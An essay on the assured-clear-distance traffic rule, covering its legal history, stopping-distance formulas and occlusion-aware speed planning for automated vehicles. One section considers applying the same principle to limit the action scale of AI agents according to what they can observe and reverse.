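# Limiting AI agents to what they can observe and reverse: does the assured-clear-distance rule carry over?

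## The rule that a driver must be able to stop within the visible distance

In traffic law, the assured-clear-distance rule (the "clear-distance rule" for short) requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see is clear. A driver who can see 30 metres ahead must be able to stop within 30 metres. American courts developed the rule in the early decades of the car, and several states wrote it into their traffic codes. Germany, the United Kingdom, the railways and merchant shipping have their own versions. The permitted speed depends on how far the driver can see and how much road the vehicle needs to stop, so it changes with bends and rain.

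Human drivers apply the rule by feel, but an automated vehicle could calculate a safe speed because its designers know roughly how far its sensors reach and how hard it can brake. The rule may also be useful to people who build AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as payment services, file systems and email accounts without a person directing each step. An agent that deletes ten thousand files after looking at ten of them is, in some sense, like a driver going too fast to stop within the distance they can see. How far that comparison holds is an open question, and any answer has to start with what the rule requires of drivers, which is more complicated than the one-sentence version.

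### How courts and legislatures built the rule

The rule began as common law, which judges develop case by case. Le Vine, Kong and colleagues (2017) describe it as a motorist's duty to keep to a speed that allows a stop within the range of vision, and they model its effect on automated traffic in *Vehicle automation and freeway ‘pipeline’ capacity in the context of legal standards*. Early judges reasoned from the reach of headlamps, so a driver whose lamps showed objects only ten feet ahead had to be able to stop in ten feet.

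Courts disagreed about whether to apply the rule so strictly. In a Chicago streetcar case, Smith (1914), in *Tracey v. Chicago Railway Co*, held that it was an error to tell a jury that a motorman is negligent whenever he runs too fast to stop short of an obstruction he could have seen with ordinary care. Michigan's courts applied the stricter rule. In *Ruth v. Vroom*, a 1928 decision, a driver had met the lights of an oncoming truck at night, steered left for the opening and struck the rear of a trailer. The court treated it as settled that driving at night too fast to stop within the distance one can see is negligence as a matter of law, which means a judge can find the driver at fault without asking a jury whether the speed was reasonable. The court said glare was no excuse, because a driver dazzled by oncoming lights has to slow down and be ready to stop at once. Later Michigan decisions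 also counted the time it takes to notice an obstacle and work the brakes, so a driver who had begun to brake within the visible distance but could not stop within it had still broken the rule.

Michigan's legislature enacted the rule in 1927, and in 1963 Justice Black of the state's Supreme Court called it "a creature of statute" with antecedents in the common law. The *Speed limits* section of the Ohio Revised Code, whose wording is typical, bars anyone from driving a motor vehicle too fast "to bring it to a stop within the assured clear distance ahead". An ordinary speeding charge in Ohio must specify the defendant's speed, but a charge under the clear-distance rule need not. Local authorities may raise some numerical limits on their roads but may not alter the basic rule. Both provisions suit an offence that depends on both speed and visibility, since 60 km/h can be lawful at noon and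 unlawful in fog on the same stretch of road.

Breaking the rule is strong evidence of negligence. In rear-end collisions, Le Vine and colleagues note, most American jurisdictions presume that the following driver was at fault. Bernhard (1956), in *Negligence*, describes a harsher Pennsylvania case in which a driver passed from bright sunlight into a dark tunnel, could not see, and failed to stop in time. The jury found for him, but the trial judge overrode the verdict, and the state's Supreme Court agreed, with one dissent, that he had been negligent as a matter of law. Such a driver has little defence other than the one for sudden emergencies, which FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Rules of the Road* outlines.

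A driver who can stop within the clear distance may still be driving too fast. Pennsylvania law also requires a speed that is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions", with regard to actual and potential hazards. A car that passes a crowded playground at 50 km/h with 80 metres of empty road ahead meets the clear-distance test but may well fail this one. Obeying the posted limit does not excuse a driver who cannot stop within the visible distance, because the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (1949) makes its numerical limits lawful speeds only subject to the basic rule. The clear-distance speed is therefore a maximum, and a car programmed to respect it will sometimes have to drive well below it to meet the other test.

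### Versions elsewhere, and why some of them halve the distance

Germany's national road code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see, and within half of it on roads so narrow that they could endanger oncoming vehicles. Under rule 126 of The Highway Code (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*), British drivers should be able to stop "well within the distance you can see to be clear". The FRA, the US federal railroad regulator, defines "restricted speed" as one that permits a stop within half the range of vision and never exceeds 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). Rule 6 of the international collision regulations at sea is looser, requiring ships to keep to a speed at which they can stop within a distance that suits the circumstances. Ships with radar must also allow for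 its limitations.

The halved distance allows for an approaching hazard. Suppose two cars meet on a single-track lane and first see each other at 30 metres. If each needs the full 30 metres to stop, they collide, because together they need 60, but they can avoid a collision if each stops in 15. The same reasoning applies to a railway line, where the hazard may be another moving train. Halving is only a convention. It works if the other party also slows in time, so a car that can stop in 15 metres would still collide with an oncoming car that needs 25.

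The railway version also suggests that anyone who adds a numerical cap to a sight-based limit should expect people to follow the cap and neglect the rest. NASA's *Restricted Speed* (2025), a safety bulletin on rail operations, warns that many crews read the definition and then run at 20 miles per hour, overlooking the part about vision. In 2026 the FRA warned of "a significant safety gap," which it attributed to misunderstanding of automatic train control's role in restricted-speed compliance. A fixed number is easier to remember than half the range of vision, and easier for equipment to enforce unless the equipment can measure the view.

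### From visible distance to permitted speed

The arithmetic behind the rule is short. Stopping distance has two parts: the distance that a vehicle covers during the reaction time, before the brakes bite, and the distance that it covers while braking. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and constant deceleration *a*, the first part is *vt* and the second is *v*²/2*a*. The visible range *d* is the distance within which a driver or sensor system can reliably detect a relevant obstacle. The fastest permitted speed is the one at which the stopping distance just equals the visible range:

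*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Multiplying by 2*a* and rearranging gives a quadratic equation, *v*² + 2*atv* − 2*ad* = 0, whose positive solution is

*v* = √(*t*²*a*² + 2*ad*) − *ta*

These examples assume a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², which Le Vine and colleagues give as the highest sustained braking in tests of a passenger car on wet pavement. With 30 metres visible, the formula gives a maximum speed of √(42.25 + 390) − 6.5 = 14.3 m/s, or about 51 km/h. With 10 metres visible, the maximum is 6.6 m/s, or about 24 km/h. With the headlamp that showed objects ten feet away, it would have been about 9 km/h. The table also has a column for a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, which Le Vine and colleagues assumed for an automated car.

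| Visible range | Permitted speed, 1 s reaction | Permitted speed, 0.4 s reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 24 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 15 m | 32 km/h | 42 km/h |
| 30 m | 51 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 50 m | 71 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 100 m | 108 km/h | 121 km/h |

The permitted speed grows more slowly than the visible distance because braking distance rises with the square of speed. Tripling the visible distance from 10 to 30 metres slightly more than doubles the permitted speed. Quick reactions matter most when the view is short, raising the permitted speed by more than a third at 10 metres and about a ninth at 100. The 15-metre row also shows the effect of the half-distance rule, under which a driver who can see 30 metres ahead on a narrow German lane must slow from 51 km/h to 32.

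The German code bars drivers from exceeding 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres. With the wet-road figures above, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 29 metres at 50 km/h. The fixed cap is therefore the stricter limit when visibility is between about 29 and 50 metres. Below that range, the duty to stop within the visible distance requires a lower speed.

The formula makes all three inputs look more certain than they are. A deceleration of 6.5 m/s² is close to the most a car can achieve in the wet, and a designer who wants to spare passengers hard braking would plan on less. At 5.0 m/s², which Le Vine and colleagues treat as the boundary between normal and emergency braking, 30 metres of visibility allows a speed of 47 km/h instead of 51. Braking also varies between stops, even for the same model of car on a dry track.

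The visible range is probably the hardest of the three to define, since it depends on what the driver is looking for. At night, a truck's tail lights are visible from much further away than a dark tyre on the road. Under German law, a driver using dipped headlights on a motorway need not match speed to the reach of the beam in two cases. The first is when the tail lights of the vehicle ahead are clearly recognisable and the gap is sufficient. The second is when reflectors mark the course of the road and, with the help of other light, obstacles are recognisable in time. In the first case, the driver may rely on indirect evidence, that another vehicle has just driven over the same ground, instead of seeing the road directly.

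### The strict reading and the narrow reading

That concession leads to the main ambiguity in the rule. A driver or sensor following another car cannot see the road surface beneath and beyond it. This blocking of the view is called occlusion, and bends, hill crests and parked vans cause it too. Suppose debris lies in the lane and the car ahead straddles it. The debris comes into the follower's view only after the car ahead has passed over it, at a distance roughly equal to the gap between the two cars.

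On the strict reading, the clear-distance rule covers that debris, and so the gap has to be at least the follower's full stopping distance. On the narrow reading, the rule covers only the vehicle ahead, which itself needs distance to stop. Le Vine and colleagues call these the "strong" and "weak" interpretations. The narrow one lets the follower subtract the leader's braking distance from its own:

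gap = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*(follower) − *v*²/2*a*(leader)

At 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second and both cars braking at 6.5 m/s², the two braking terms cancel, so the follower needs only the 28 metres it covers before it starts braking. Under the strict reading, it needs 87 metres. Even without the strict reading, the follower needs more than 28 metres if it plans to brake more gently than the leader might. In their baseline case, Le Vine and colleagues assume that the leader brakes at 8.6 m/s², the best sustained figure for dry pavement, and the follower at 5.0 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds. At 100 km/h, this requires about 43 metres between bumpers.

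Legal sources differ on which of the two readings applies, and some include both. Le Vine and colleagues cite a 1986 Louisiana decision that found a driver negligent for running into a herd of cows standing on a state highway, but they add that courts have not always required drivers to stop for an unexpected stationary object. One section of the German code requires drivers to be able to stop within the visible stretch, and another requires a gap large enough, as a rule, to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. In Britain, Rule 126 of The Highway Code contains both readings. It advises drivers never to get closer than the overall stopping distance, which is the strict reading, and then to allow at least two seconds on high-speed roads. A driver can follow the two-second advice and still be closer than the stopping distance. At 70 miles per hour, two seconds is about 63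 metres, while a car that brakes at 8.6 m/s² after a one-second reaction needs 88 metres to stop.

Most human drivers leave the question vague and routinely follow more closely than a strict reading of the rule would permit, but for an automated vehicle someone has to settle it in advance, in code.

### A speed limit and an operating domain

Makers of automated vehicles already work under another kind of limit, the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, for which they designed an automated driving system. A domain might include divided highways by day, in dry weather or rain but not snow, at up to 100 km/h. The maker sets the domain beforehand, and it determines whether the system may drive at all.

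The clear-distance speed varies within that boundary. Suppose the car nears a crest at 100 km/h and can see only 40 metres of road. It is still on a divided highway, by day, in the rain, so it has not left its domain, but with a one-second reaction time the formula now gives a maximum of 62 km/h. If snow starts to fall, the system has to end the trip safely or hand over to a person, even with 200 metres of clear road ahead, because its makers never designed it for snow at any speed.

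The two limits depend on each other. The domain determines the worst reaction time and braking that the formula has to assume. Le Vine and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.4 seconds rather than the 0.2 seconds estimated earlier for ideal light and weather, partly because a vehicle cannot predict whether conditions will be ideal when it has to brake. A manufacturer that widens the domain to include worse roads and weather must therefore either accept a lower speed for the same visible distance or build a vehicle that can detect the conditions it is in.

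### The proposed correspondence with AI agents

The proposal borrows the structure of the rule for AI agents that traffic law does not cover, such as one that pays invoices or reorganises a company's files. It would limit what an agent does according to how much of the situation it can see and how well it can stop and put things right. The terms would correspond as follows.

| Driving | AI agent |
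| --- | --- |
| Visible range | What the agent can observe before it acts, such as file contents, account balances and permissions |
| Reaction time | Detection delay: the time between a harmful action and someone or something noticing it |
| Braking | Halting the agent and reversing what it did |
| Speed | Action scale: how much the agent does before anyone checks, in number, speed, value and reach of its actions |

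Other parts of the vocabulary carry over fairly naturally. The tools and accounts that a company lets an agent use resemble an operational design domain, and the action scale can vary from task to task within it. Occlusion corresponds to whatever the agent cannot inspect, such as a spreadsheet on a colleague's laptop that depends on a shared file. A rule close to the strict reading would require the agent to allow for such a spreadsheet before it deletes the file, while one close to the narrow reading would require it to allow only for the dependencies on record.

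Some of the arithmetic also carries over. If an agent issues five refunds a minute under a mistaken policy and nobody notices for two hours, it issues 600 wrong refunds before anyone starts to stop it. This corresponds to the *vt* term of the stopping distance, and a company can reduce it by slowing the agent or noticing sooner. The *v*² term has no obvious equivalent because software has no momentum, although jobs already in a queue may still run after the halt.

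The analogy is strained in at least two places. First, the clear-distance formula works because view and stopping distance are both in metres and can be compared, but no common unit relates what an agent has read to what it might break. The second difficulty seems more serious. A driver who obeys the rule detects the obstacle and stops before reaching it, so nothing needs repair. With an agent, detection delay starts only once the harmful action has happened. The 600 refunds have gone out by the time anyone reacts, and halting the agent does not bring them back. The action itself has to be reversed, which is possible only if somebody can fully restore the earlier state. Moving a file to another folder is normally reversible in this sense, but sending an email to a customer is not.

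## The view that speed must allow for anything that could be hidden

Nobody can undo a collision with a pedestrian, so a car has to prevent the harm by stopping in time. Courts have applied the strict reading to things already in the lane, such as debris or cows. A more demanding version also covers people who have not yet stepped into the lane. A street may be clear for 100 metres but lined with parked vans, and a child could walk out from behind any of them. On this view, an automated car should pass each van slowly enough to stop if a child steps out.

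Graubohm, Salem and colleagues acknowledge in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) that even prudent human drivers seldom slow to a crawl beside parked vehicles. The main argument for asking more of an automated car is that its developers decide in advance how every car in the fleet will choose its speed, whereas a human driver chooses on the spot and has to defend that choice if something goes wrong.

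A single driver can fairly call a rare event bad luck, but the developer of a large fleet can expect it to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a child steps out once in every ten million passes of a parked van. A driver who passes 20 vans a day would wait nearly 1,400 years on average for it to happen. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each passing 200 vans a day, would meet such a child every five days on average. The developer knows this will happen and has chosen how fast the cars will be going when it does.

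The developer's choice also leaves a record. The design documents either contain an assumed walking speed and reaction time or show that nobody considered the matter. An investigator can read the documents after a crash, whereas a court can only guess at what a driver was thinking.

The person behind the van never accepted the risk and gains nothing from the passengers' quicker journey. German law lets drivers trust, to some extent, that adults on the pavement will obey the rules, but not that children will. If the car's sensors cannot detect who is behind the van, there is no way to tell whether this principle applies. Lack of consent is not a sufficient objection by itself, because nobody on the pavement has agreed to ordinary traffic either. It is a stronger objection when one company sets the risk for a whole city and could have set it lower.

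Regulators had given developers little guidance when Graubohm and colleagues wrote. The EU's approval rules for automated vehicles called for "risk minimising behaviour" around hidden pedestrians but specified no speed. They required a car to avoid a crossing pedestrian only if the time left before the collision exceeded a minimum, and that minimum rose with the car's speed, so faster cars had to avoid fewer collisions. Standard tests gave no more guidance. In one Euro NCAP test, part of the European crash-test programme, a child-sized dummy emerges from behind a parked vehicle at 5 km/h. The test measures how well the car brakes for the dummy, but not whether it should have slowed beforehand.

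### Assuming a person behind every parked van

Graubohm and colleagues turned this view into a speed limit that a car could calculate as it drives. If an area that the sensors cannot see is large enough to hide a person, their model treats it as though someone, possibly a child, is there and about to cross.

The car then checks whether that person could get in front of it. The person has to cover the distance *d* from the nearest possible hiding place to the edge of the car's path, at an assumed speed *u*. The car, travelling at speed *v*, has to cover the distance *s* to the point where it would hit them. The person can get there in time if

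*d*/*u* ≤ *s*/*v*

If this condition fails, the model sets no limit. The person could still run into the side of the car, but that could happen even if the car were stationary. If the condition holds, the car must be able to stop within *s*, so the clear-distance formula gives its maximum speed, with *s* in place of the visible range.

For their main example, Graubohm and colleagues chose a reaction time of 1 second, a deceleration of 6.5 m/s² and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, slightly higher than the Euro NCAP dummy's.

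The nearest hiding place depends on the sensors. Imagine a line of sight from the sensor past the front corner of the parked van. Anyone standing just beyond the van and behind that line is invisible. As the car approaches, the line swings round and the nearest hiding place moves back from the road. On a straight street,

*d* = *g* + *w*(*g* + *y*)/(*s* − *x*)

where *g* is the gap between the car and the van, *w* is the width of the hidden person, and *x* and *y* locate the sensor relative to the car's front corner on the van's side. The value of *y* is the distance across the car, while *x* is negative for a sensor behind the front bumper.

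The table shows this calculation for a 1-metre gap, a child 25 centimetres wide, and a sensor at the far front corner of a car 2.1 metres wide.

| Distance to crossing point | Nearest hiding place | Child's time to reach car's path | Speed from formula | Car's time to crossing point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 1.04 m | 0.65 s | 39 km/h | 1.84 s |
| 10 m | 1.08 m | 0.67 s | 24 km/h | 1.51 s |
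| 5 m | 1.16 m | 0.72 s | 14 km/h | 1.30 s |
| 2 m | 1.39 m | 0.87 s | 6 km/h | 1.14 s |
| 1 m | 1.78 m | 1.11 s | limit lifts | 1.07 s |

At 2 metres, the child could still arrive before the car. At 1 metre, the car would get there first even at the formula's 3.4 km/h, so the limit no longer applies. The lowest permitted speed, slightly under 1 m/s (about 3.6 km/h), comes just before the limit stops applying. This fits Graubohm and colleagues' simulation of a 1-metre gap, in which the limit also fell below 1 m/s for a short stretch.

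### Side clearance and sensor position

A wider gap helps more than almost anything else the car can do. Each extra metre adds at least 0.6 seconds to the time a walking child needs to reach the car's path. In the example above, widening the gap from 1 metre to 2 raises the lowest permitted speed from under 4 km/h to between 16 and 17. On a 50 km/h street, a gap of about 3.3 metres removes the cap, because a child who appears when the car is too close to stop is too far away to get in front of it. A car with room to move over should therefore do so, and the cap matters mainly where oncoming traffic or a narrow street leaves it no room.

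Sensor position matters because a sensor near the front bumper sees round the corner of the van earlier. Suppose the same car had only one sensor, in the middle of the roof and 2 metres behind the bumper. With a 1-metre gap, a child could stay hidden within 1.26 metres of the car's path until the car reached the crossing point, and would need less than 0.8 seconds to step out. At the permitted speed, the car always needs more than 1 second to get there, since the formula allows for a 1-second reaction. The limit would therefore never lift, and the car would keep slowing as it approached and, if it followed the formula exactly, would never get past. Graubohm and colleagues say only that roof-mounted or windscreen-mounted sensors would make the slowing "even more dramatic". But a roof sensor could do better beside a low car with a flat bonnet, because it might see over the top.

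### Three recreational vehicles in a narrow street

In the main simulation, which was deliberately hard, an automated concept car 2.1 metres wide drove down a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and passed three large recreational vehicles. Oncoming traffic forced it to within 0.325 metres of them. Graubohm and colleagues compared a car that made no allowance for hidden people with one that used their example assumptions. They also tried extreme assumptions, with very slow reactions, black ice, and pedestrians who sprint into the road.

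| Allowance for hidden people | Travel time | Lowest calculated limit | Average speed beside the vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.8 s | none | 8.33 m/s |
| Example assumptions | 29.1 s | 0.46 m/s | 2.86 m/s |
| Extreme assumptions | 76.0 s | 0.0064 m/s | 0.52 m/s |

Under the example assumptions, the car slowed below walking pace at each vehicle, with braking that Graubohm and colleagues call extremely uncomfortable. Under the extreme assumptions, the lowest speed limit works out at 23 metres an hour.

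Even the slower journeys are not safe against everything that could be hidden. A car that obeys its limit still carries a residual risk, because the limit's assumptions can fail. Even young children can run at 10 km/h, and assuming that speed in the 1-metre example would cut the lowest permitted speed from 3.6 km/h to about 1.5 km/h. In winter, a car may brake at less than 1 m/s². The model also ignores the possibility that someone could jump out of one of the parked vehicles. "Anything that could be hidden" therefore has no natural bound, and a developer who adopts the strict view still has to choose which assumptions to make, such as how fast a hidden child could run.

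Graubohm and colleagues conclude that the behaviour they simulated is unsuitable for safe automated driving. Mobileye, which develops automated driving technology, had already called speeds based on the fastest possible pedestrian "too defensive". Graubohm and colleagues suggest changing streets so that nobody can step out right beside moving traffic, or reaching a public consensus that some collisions with hidden pedestrians are unavoidable. They think developers should not decide alone in which dangerous situations a car need not avoid a collision.

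That conclusion is a better answer to the fleet argument than a very low speed would be. If the trouble is that one company sets the risk for people who never agreed to it, a lower speed chosen by the same company solves only part of the problem.

### Keeping a stop available

Occlusions have led to collisions. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) cite three involving Waymo robotaxis in 2023 and 2024. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car in one collision and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a vehicle turning left. The injuries were minor, and the reports assigned no blame.

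Their response is a contingency planner, which prepares an emergency manoeuvre alongside the plan the car is expected to follow. The clear-distance formula still applies, because a car that must be able to stop in 15 metres has to drive slowly enough to do so. But the planner can avoid slowing the car more than necessary, or braking late and hard.

The planner updates its plan every 0.2 seconds. It samples many possible speed profiles for the next five seconds and puts each through two tests, which Nyberg and colleagues call "hope" and "prepare". A profile passes "hope" if the car would hit nothing, provided visible traffic behaves as predicted and nothing emerges from the hidden area. It passes "prepare" if the car could still brake safely to a stop whatever hidden traffic did. To check this, the planner calculates every position a hidden vehicle could reach, given limits on its speed and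 acceleration. The emergency manoeuvre is to brake as hard as possible after a delay of one 0.2-second cycle.

If no profile passes both tests, the car carries out the emergency stop it checked in the previous cycle. It therefore always has a safe stop available, as long as it started with one and the assumptions about other traffic hold. The tests also allow a profile based on the assumption that the road ahead will turn out to be empty, because the car will see more of the road before it has to commit.

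Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. Its target speed was 54 km/h, at which it would need 25.5 metres to stop, assuming a 0.2-second delay and a deceleration of 5 m/s². To stop within 15 metres, it could travel at no more than about 41 km/h. They tested three planners, each in two scenarios: one with an empty road beyond the crest and one with a stationary vehicle hidden there.

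The planner that ignored occlusions kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time when the vehicle came into view. A safety filter was then added to override the planner when a plan might lead to a collision with something hidden. The filter did nothing for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not there was a vehicle ahead. This stopped the car just in time when the road was blocked, but on the empty road the car sped up again until the filter intervened again. The contingency planner slowed before the crest, never needed the filter, and also stopped in time for the hidden vehicle.

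This is probably the most encouraging result so far for supporters of the strict view, because the car drove without lurching and kept its guaranteed ability to stop. But the simulation covered a single lane and assumed that the car detects everything in its line of sight. It also assumed that hidden vehicles ahead were stationary or moving away, never coming towards the car, so a narrow two-way lane would need something like the German half-distance rule. The guarantee covers only traffic that obeys the rules, which excludes a child who runs out from between parked vans into the path of a car with right of way.

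### Slowing less by accepting some risk

Earlier planners show that caution can leave a car stuck. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), a simulated car approached a crossing hidden by a large parked vehicle. It slowed to about 2 m/s, which also reduced how far ahead its steering planner looked. By the time it needed to go around the parked vehicle, it was too close to do so.

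Some recent planners are much quicker, but they generally relax the guarantee. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that computes a faster "exploration" path and a more cautious fallback together. The two paths share their first half-second, so the car can delay choosing between them. At a simulated blind intersection, the car got through in 12.5 seconds, compared with 16.4 and 17.9 for two rival planners. It never dropped below 1.64 m/s, while the rivals stopped or very nearly did. A version that ignored occlusions crashed. The planner caps speed using an estimate of how likely hidden vehicles are to be in the way. When that estimate passes a threshold, the cap falls to a preset minimum speed but no lower, so the planner cannot guarantee that the car will stop short of anything that might emerge.

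Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, are more open about the trade-off. They note that when something blocks the view ahead, there may be no way of driving that is certain to be safe, and the car might have to wait until it could see the whole hidden area. They therefore let the designer choose an acceptable probability of collision. Advance simulations estimate the chance of getting through safely from each position and speed. When that chance falls below the required level, the controller adjusts the car's acceleration to raise it, and otherwise the car drives normally.

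In one setting with a required safety level of 90%, their car took 26.94 seconds to cross an intersection, while a controller that braked whenever it detected any risk took 55.49 seconds. The faster car was safe in 49 of 50 runs and the slower one in all 50, a difference of only one run. In another setting, only the more cautious controller had an unsafe run. A cruise controller with no allowance for occlusions was also safe in every run in the first setting, which suggests that the test was not demanding. One unsafe run in 50 would be intolerable for a fleet, although pedestrians in this simulation stepped out every few seconds, far more often than on most streets. The method gives the fleet argument a stated probability that outsiders can dispute.

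Learned driving systems give no such number, but they can learn to slow early. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used simulations of pedestrians emerging from behind vehicles to train three models that turn camera images into driving plans. Two of the models improved mainly by slowing before the blind spot, and still braked weakly once the pedestrian appeared. On a test track, one of these two safely drove a full-size car past a pedestrian dummy in four of five trials, compared with one of five before training. The car was travelling at 2.87 m/s instead of 3.98 m/s when the dummy emerged, which left 3.6 seconds before the conflict point instead of 1.9. Five trials are very few, and a version with further training passed the dummy safely in only two. Luo and colleagues also found that a low collision rate can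 be misleading. Before training, the third model had no pedestrian collisions in one set of simulations because it barely moved and never got past the hazard.

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much slowing down helps. The researchers inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic and searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres for a safe response. The table covers encounters in which the search found no escape after the hazard appeared, but did find one when the car could see the hazard earlier. Distances are medians over four seconds with the hazard removed.

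| How the car drives | Pedestrian collisions | Distance | Vehicle collisions | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responds only to visible traffic | 100% | 40.9 m | 100% | 62.7 m |
| Drives slower throughout | 11.6% | 23.9 m | 11.1% | 36.7 m |
| Assumes hidden road users | 23.7% | 17.1 m | 16.0% | 49.3 m |

The figure of 100% is unsurprising, because the search had already ruled out a late escape for a car driving in much the same way. The other two rows show that, with pedestrians, assuming hidden road users reduced the distance travelled more than simply driving slower did, and prevented fewer collisions. With vehicles, it let the car travel about a third further than driving slower did, but with a somewhat higher collision rate. The samples are small (61 pedestrian and 31 vehicle encounters), and some cars avoided a collision only because they were too slow or too late for the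 encounter to happen as planned.

Ma and colleagues also reran the search with the original car driving 20% slower. In about half of the pedestrian and cyclist encounters that the car could previously have avoided only by seeing the hazard earlier, it could now avoid the hazard after it appeared. If that holds on real streets, a car could gain much of the protection the strict view seeks by slowing from 50 km/h to 40 km/h, without having to slow to walking pace.

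## The view that speed need allow only for what can reasonably be foreseen

A car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway can be surrounded by other vehicles. No speed guarantees that none of them will swerve into it, and the only way to rule that out is to keep the car off the road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use this example in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to argue that absolute safety is impossible. They propose planning for the worst reasonable behaviour of others instead of the worst possible, and holding anyone who behaves worse than that responsible for any resulting collision.

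Traffic law often works in a similar way. The strict view gives a developer no basis for deciding how fast a hidden child might run, and a standard of reasonable foresight seems to solve this by limiting the speeds the developer must allow for. But a car cannot apply that standard until somebody has turned "reasonable" into metres per second, and attempts to do so have produced very different speeds.

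### What the law excuses

American courts qualify the clear-distance rule with the sudden-emergency exception. As Le Vine and colleagues describe it, the exception generally excuses a driver who hits a vehicle, object or person that moved suddenly and unexpectedly into the car's path. For example, courts do not usually hold a driver liable for injuring a child who darts out from behind vehicles stopped in traffic, if the car's speed was reasonable and the driver had broken no traffic rule. The court reasoned similarly in *Decker v. Wofford* (1960), where a vehicle changed lanes abruptly and ended up directly in front of another.

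Florida's courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent, but the judges in *Tozier v. Jarvis* (1985) listed three ways to rebut the presumption. According to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), the driver can show that the rear vehicle failed mechanically, that the vehicle in front stopped unexpectedly or changed lanes suddenly, or that the vehicle in front stopped illegally.

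The exception does not cover hazards that the driver should have foreseen. In *Coppola v. Jameson* (1972), the court refused to apply it to stationary features that drivers can reasonably expect, such as a hill crest. The driver can see the crest and knows that it hides the road beyond.

A row of parked vans has features of both these cases. Like a crest, the vans are stationary and visible, which suggests that the driver should slow down. But the child behind them moves, and the exception exists for sudden movement. A developer can't use the exception to decide how fast to pass the vans, because it protects only drivers whose speed was already reasonable.

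Ordinary driving is not a reliable guide to what is reasonable either. Le Vine and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate that a driver on an unlit road at night would have to keep to about 20 miles per hour (32 km/h) to stop in time for a pedestrian in dark clothes. Traffic on many unlit roads goes faster than that, and posted limits allow it. Courts have still found drivers negligent for breaking the clear-distance rule at night.

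Under the German principle of trust, drivers may to some extent rely on adults to obey the rules, but not on children or, as Graubohm and colleagues note, on adults who show clear signs of impaired judgement. This principle is more useful to a developer than the American exception because it establishes in advance what a driver may assume. The American exception is applied afterwards to decide whether to excuse the driver, and it can excuse one who has hit a child.

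It is doubtful whether developers can rely on the human driver's excuse. Courts are lenient in emergencies partly because a driver has little or no time to think, but a developer chooses the car's response long before the emergency. Le Vine and colleagues suggest that courts might therefore be less sympathetic to developers than to individual drivers. Courts are also lenient because the emergency was unexpected, but the developer of a large fleet can expect some children to step out in front of its cars.

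### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, defines a safe distance for each kind of encounter. A situation becomes dangerous when two road users are too close both lengthways and sideways. Each then has a "proper response", which usually means braking at no less than a set rate after a set reaction time. Anyone who fails to make it is responsible for a resulting collision. The model is meant to capture common-sense judgements about fault and does not claim to reproduce the law.

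For one car following another, the safe distance is

gap = *vt* + *bt*²/2 + (*v* + *bt*)²/2*a*(follower) − *v*(leader)²/2*a*(leader)

where *v* is the follower's speed, *t* is its reaction time and *b* is the hardest it might accelerate before it reacts. This is the formula for the narrow reading of the clear-distance rule, with an allowance for a follower that happens to be speeding up when the leader brakes. In Le Vine and colleagues' baseline case, the follower needed a gap of about 43 metres at 100 km/h. If it might also be accelerating at 2 m/s², the RSS gap is 48 metres.

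The last term subtracts the leader's braking distance, which depends on how hard the leader might brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat that figure as a bound on reasonable behaviour, which need not match what the leader can physically do. Suppose the bound is 8.6 m/s², but the leader hits a stationary lorry that the follower could not see, and stops almost at once. A follower 48 metres behind at a steady 100 km/h, braking at 5.0 m/s² after 0.4 seconds, would have done nothing wrong under RSS but would hit the wreck at about 72 km/h. Even if it braked at 8.6 m/s², it would hit at about 42 km/h.

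RSS requires more caution with oncoming traffic than the half-distance rules do. It adds the distances the two cars need to stop, so a car that needs 15 metres and one that needs 25 must be at least 40 metres apart. It also requires a car to respond to bad driving it can see. A car with a green light still has to brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop, on the principle that right of way "is given, not taken". The assumption that others will behave reasonably therefore matters most before anyone has misbehaved, or where the car cannot see.

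### Hidden cars and hidden children

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car leaving a car park into a narrow street with a limit of 30 km/h, where a building or fence blocks the view. If the driver had to allow for a hidden car coming at any speed, the driver could never pull out. They suggest assuming that a hidden car is going no faster than 60 km/h, twice the limit. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6.5 m/s², a car at 60 km/h needs 38 metres to stop. The driver can therefore creep forward until that much of the street is visible. A hidden car at 120 km/h would need 119 metres and might well hit the emerging car, but under RSS the speeding driver would be solely responsible.

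This seems a sensible compromise because it allows for a good deal of bad driving, and the person it leaves unprotected is an adult who can choose to slow down. Cases involving hidden pedestrians proved harder.

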